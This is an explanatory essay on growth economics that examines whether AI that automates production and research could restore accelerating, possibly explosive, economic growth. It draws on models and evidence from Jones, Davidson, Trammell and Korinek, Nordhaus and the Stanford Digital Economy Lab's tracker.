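How quickly this would slow technological growth depends on β. Jones calculates that if technology is growing by 2% a year and its long-run rate is 1%, half of the slowdown takes 14 years when β is 3, 41 years when it is 1, and about two centuries when it is 0.2. So the dispute over patents matters for forecasts even if both sides accept that β is above 0.

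The number of researchers could also grow considerably. Jones counts fewer than 10 million among more than 7 billion people, and women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. With γ at one-third, tripling the number of researchers would eventually raise output per person by about 44%. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add roughly 0.2 percentage points a year. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* likewise argues that this difficulty alone need not end growth. But research effort has to keep rising, whether through population growth, a larger share of people in research or, perhaps, AI systems that do research.

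### Which measure answers which question

Output per person is the right measure of living standards, although it leaves out health and the value of new goods. Dividing by population is correct despite the Malthusian objection, because a peasant in 1500 gained nothing from living among more peasants. In the leading economy, growth in output per person rose during industrialisation and has not clearly risen since.

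Total output is the better measure of an economy's size, including how much a society can spend on research, armies or buildings. It is also useful for studying how size feeds back into growth in a Malthusian economy, where output, population and technology rise together. Since the demographic transition, the number of researchers has been a more direct measure of the effort going into new ideas, because total output can now grow without population growth.

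Measuring the pace of technological change requires an estimate of productivity, which neither measure provides. For modern economies, this is usually total factor productivity, but that also changes when countries use their resources better or worse. Jones notes that it fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, although people there had surely not lost technological knowledge.

Multiplying population growth by land's share of output gives an estimate of the pace of technological progress in a Malthusian economy. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. If land's share was one-third, technology improved by about 0.012% a year in the first period and 0.024% in the second. US total factor productivity has grown by about 1% a year over the past half-century, roughly forty times the second rate. These estimates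 suggest that technological progress was speeding up before income growth did, and that most of the speed-up came after 1600. The early doubling depends on an uncertain population figure for the year 1.

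## What the historical record implies about growth with AI

Falling fertility ended the cycle in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas. Davidson made the fullest early case for very fast growth in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, arguing that AI could restart this cycle. If AI systems and robots can do people's work, including research, a society can use extra output to build more of them. They would then produce more goods and ideas, making it possible to build still more. Davidson calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year, enough to double it every 2.6 years.

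### A simple model of the restored feedback

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, give a model that shows what this would take. Human population stays constant, and there are two equations:

output = A × K^α

technology growth = a constant × K^ξ / A^β

A is technology and K is capital, which now includes robots and the computers that run AI. The exponent α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and ξ does the same for research. As in Jones's model, β sets how quickly further gains in technology become harder.

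If people invest a constant share of output, capital stays roughly proportional to output, so K is proportional to A × K^α. Dividing both by K^α shows that K^(1−α) is proportional to A. Capital and output are therefore both proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and the second equation becomes

technology growth = a constant × A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth speeds up without limit, and reaches infinity at a finite date, if ξ/(1−α) is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is greater, growth fades unless the human population grows. (Capital would lag behind output in an accelerating economy, but this does not change the condition.)

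Since A is proportional to output^(1−α), the scale exponent for output is

B = ξ − β × (1 − α)

This has the same form as the result for a Malthusian economy, in which B was λ − β × land's share of output. In that economy, land was the only input that extra output could not increase. Here 1−α covers human labour as well as land. AI raises B by moving work from people to machines, because extra output still increases the number of machines but no longer increases the number of people.

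The rows below use a β of 3, the estimate for the whole US economy.

| What machines do | α | ξ | B | Growth with a constant human population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of production, no research | 0.33 | 0 | −2 | Fades |
| A third of production, all research | 0.33 | 1 | −1 | Fades |
| Two-thirds of production, all research | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | Exponential |
| Four-fifths of production, all research | 0.80 | 1 | 0.4 | Speeds up without limit |
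| Everything, with land's share at 5% | 0.95 | 1 | 0.85 | Speeds up without limit |

If β were 1 instead, B in the second row would be about 0.33, and automating research would be enough by itself. So this result, too, depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is disputed.

Growth can also become very fast without a singularity. Suppose machines do all the work, land's share is 5%, and technology improves by 1% a year regardless of research spending. Long-run growth is then 1% / (1−α), where α is capital's share. That is 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when α is a third. If land doesn't limit output, the growth rate itself rises exponentially and without limit, though output is still finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double in number one year and triple the next.

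### Extending the curve and changing the economy

The argument that a change in how people produce things could cause explosive growth doesn't depend on extrapolating past output. It is much stronger than the argument that such growth will come because the curve of past output predicts it.

Davidson reports that growth first exceeds 30% in 2043 on Roodman's fitted curve, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. When Davidson kept the same tendency to accelerate but started from the world's actual growth over the past 20 years, which is much slower than the curve implies, explosive growth came about 40 years later. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested a delay of at least 20 to 40 years because slow periods tend to persist. A more fundamental problem is that the curve assumes extra output still leads to extra people, which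 has not been true since the demographic transition. Davidson therefore would not trust such models unless AI can replace workers.

The second claim depends on what AI systems will be able to do and how strongly output and research respond to them. Many of the models behind it are ordinary models that economists built to explain steady growth since 1900. When Davidson changed one assumption in these models, letting capital replace labour, they typically produced explosive growth.

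History still matters to this claim, though less directly. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that if better data showed that past growth did not accelerate smoothly, the theoretical case would still hold, because it never rested on those data, but the overall case would be somewhat weaker. That seems right, since a long record of acceleration would be evidence that the feedback works in real economies and not just in equations. But even a perfect fit to past growth would not give the values of α and ξ for an economy run by machines.

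Growth rates have reached unprecedented levels before, so 30% growth can't be ruled out just because it is far outside anything people have seen. Davidson points out that this common objection would also have ruled out the earlier rises. His reply works equally well if the growth rate rose in steps, but it doesn't show that another rise is likely.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. This figure is the product of a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance of over a third that it would then cause such growth. The 10% is a lower bound, and an appendix to Davidson's report gives about 30%. Without such AI, Davidson expected growth to slow as population growth slows.

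### Whether automating research would be enough

AI may automate research well before it can do most other work. On the usual estimates, this alone would raise long-run growth only a little. Trammell and Korinek's figures imply that automating research would raise long-run technology growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the human population grows by 1% a year.

Growth could look very different in the short run. By one calculation, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years, and five more years at this pace would multiply it by 64. Even if the resulting burst of progress were temporary, it could last long enough to produce machines that do all other work.

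Research on AI itself may also run into diminishing returns more slowly. Automated research in this simple form can cause explosive growth only if λ/β exceeds 1, and for the economy as a whole it is about a third. Trammell and Korinek put the ratio at about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for software, before allowing for help from other industries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that software efficiency is so important because it has the same effect as population growth in Jones's model. If an AI researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Making each system more capable raises the limit on what research can achieve but doesn't add workers.

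*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the simple model to several research sectors that speed each other up. Growth becomes explosive if these links, together with the extra research that higher output pays for, outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This differs so much from the second row of the table because progress has been much easier in software and chips than in the average industry. The result depends on the assumption that recent AI trends continue once machines do the research.

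Judgements about the separate loops are less certain. Researchers at Forethought put the chance at about 50% that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating, 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for higher chip production alone. These odds are for AI progress, which could accelerate for some time before world output did.

Progress may also depend on experience that only a working economy can supply. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy whose activity generates data that allow machines to take over more tasks. In the model, more data or more capital alone gives only finite growth, but when each increases the other, output becomes infinite in a finite time. If this describes AI better than a model of AI researchers working in a data centre, explosive growth would not be possible until the physical economy had grown.

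### Tasks that resist automation

The most serious objection is that a few tasks only people can do could hold back the rest of the economy. In an economy with 100 workers and 100 essential tasks, needed in fixed proportions, output doubles if plentiful machines take over 50 tasks, because two workers can then do each remaining one. Output reaches ten times its original level when machines do 90 tasks, and a hundred times when they do 99. But whenever automation stops, growth stops too, however good the machines become at their own tasks.

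Keeping output growing by 2% a year requires automating about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, while 30% growth requires automating about 23%. Steady automation can therefore accompany steady growth for a very long time, as it has since the nineteenth century. AI would have to automate work many times faster to change that.

Economists who use such models disagree mainly about speed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes recent work by Jones, some of it with Christopher Tonetti, in which hard-to-improve "weak links" slow growth even as AI takes over much of production and research. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Both results are consistent with the 100-task example, but nobody knows how long the last tasks will take to automate.

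People also keep inventing new tasks, which may delay the point at which machines can do them all. Trammell and Korinek reply that humans have a limited set of abilities, so machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too. This argument is convincing for most work, but not where customers want a human, as they may in childcare, sport or religion. If people came to spend most of their money on such services, growth in measured output would depend on them.

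### Physical limits

Payments for natural resources make up less than 5% of the world's income, and that share is not clearly rising, so resources are unlikely to prevent faster growth from starting. Trammell and Korinek also note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight brings it to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in line with output, it would reach the limit set by sunlight in nearly 300 years with growth of 3% a year, but in about 32 years with growth of 30%.

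Greater energy efficiency could postpone it. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion since the first electronic computers. That is poor evidence about the rest of the economy, since nobody expects similar savings in making steel or growing wheat. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, add that people tend to respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more. They think explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment.

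Other delays could come from regulation, mining, slow experiments and the time people take to adjust. Davidson gave less than a 50% chance that any such bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, partly because people already manage businesses that grow that fast. But a fast-growing business can hire workers and buy supplies from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole can't do. The better argument is that people would have an enormous incentive to remove bottlenecks, and that a single country might be enough to start the process.

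### What experts expect

Experts on growth have mostly not expected such an acceleration. In the most thorough survey that Davidson could find in 2021, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. The survey did not mention advanced AI or the long-run acceleration, and the respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

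By 2026, published forecasts varied widely. O'Neill and colleagues found low estimates in which AI adds a few percent to world output over a decade, or a few tenths of a percentage point a year, and high ones in which growth becomes superexponential. The forecasters differ mainly in what they assume about AI. Most AI researchers expect AI that can do almost any intellectual task, but most economists do not. The low estimates also consider only the abilities of models such as GPT-4, from 2023. They may be reasonable for that technology, but they are a weak basis for predicting growth with much better systems.

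### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs in economic data that growth was about to take off because information technology was replacing labour, which should appear in other statistics first. The most important of these is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace one input with another as relative prices change. If it is above 1, an input that keeps getting cheaper takes a growing share of spending. If it is below 1, the scarce input takes a growing share, and the economy ends up growing only as fast as that input allows.

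In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25, held labour constant and let the technology of capital improve by 10% a year. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income reached about 80%. Nordhaus then looked for six signs of such a process in US data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015.

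| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Time to a singularity if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | – |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | – |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive: up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Around 2100, give or take 20 years |
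| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio fell slowly | – |
| Rising share of information technology in capital | Positive, but slow | More than 100 years |
| Unmeasured gains that appear as faster productivity growth outside information technology | Negative | – |

The cost of computing fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but cheaper computing can dominate growth only if consumers spend a rising share of their money on whatever gets cheaper. In a separate test covering 89 categories of consumer spending, Nordhaus found that this share tended to fall slightly, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

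Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and repeated this conclusion in the version published in 2021. This is hard to dispute for the years that the data cover. The dates in the last column are less trustworthy, because extending a slow trend assumes that it will not accelerate, which is the point in question. Davidson took the tests as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040 but not in the second half of the century.

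The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's signs and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output because growth driven by machines might eventually lower that ratio. If it did, Nordhaus's negative result would not be evidence against a singularity.

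On 1 July 2026 the lab rated six of its twelve indicators neutral, including growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity. Four gave mild evidence of a transformation: real interest rates, electricity generation, and the shares of computing equipment and software in capital. Two gave strong evidence: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in all business capital. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

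The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The lab compares recent figures with 2010 levels, so a trend that began long before modern AI counts as evidence if it just continues, and both strong ratings come from such trends. Heavy spending on data centres could also produce most of the mild signals, even if the data centres make no one more productive.

### What acceleration caused by AI would look like

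A boom in AI investment raises output while it lasts. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would also speed up in industries that only use AI, and output would keep growing even where businesses could not find more staff. Capital's share of income would head towards 100%. Interest rates would rise, because businesses would borrow to buy machines that quickly pay for themselves, and people who expected to be much richer would have little reason to save. The lab also traces each dollar spent on electronics through the supply chain to see how much ends up with owners of capital. If all of it did, machines would in effect be building machines without human help. The share going to owners of capital has been flat or falling slightly.

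Explosive growth would also require the growth rate to keep rising. If it rose from 2% to 4% a year and then levelled off, the change would be historic, but it would look like one more step up rather than the start of an explosion.

Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Stanford lab, saw an early sign in US productivity. He estimated that it rose by about 2.7% in 2025, after averaging 1.4% a year over the previous decade. Part of the evidence was a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, so the same output is attributed to fewer workers. One good year is weak evidence, and the lab's own tracker later showed no break in labour productivity.

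*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. With ordinary data, this may not be possible until late in the process. If growth starts at 2% a year and B is 0.5, growth averages only 2.1% over the next ten years. US productivity growth has varied by about 1.5 points from year to year since the Second World War, so a ten-year average is uncertain by about half a point, five times the 0.1-point difference between accelerating and steady growth. Only much stronger feedback would be detectable quickly.

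If AI accelerated growth, the acceleration would appear in output per person as well as in total output, unlike in a Malthusian economy, because machine workers add to output but aren't counted in the population. If output rose 16-fold while the human population stayed constant, output per person would also rise 16-fold. At 30% a year, this would take less than eleven years. Growth per person in the leading economies would clearly no longer be steady.

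Typical incomes may not rise with the average. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 15% while output rose 16-fold, total wages would quadruple. If it fell to 3%, they would drop by a fifth, even though there would be enough output to make everyone far richer. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, depending on how closely machines resemble workers, how scarce land is and which technologies improve fastest. If wages fell, people who own no capital would depend on how governments shared the gains.
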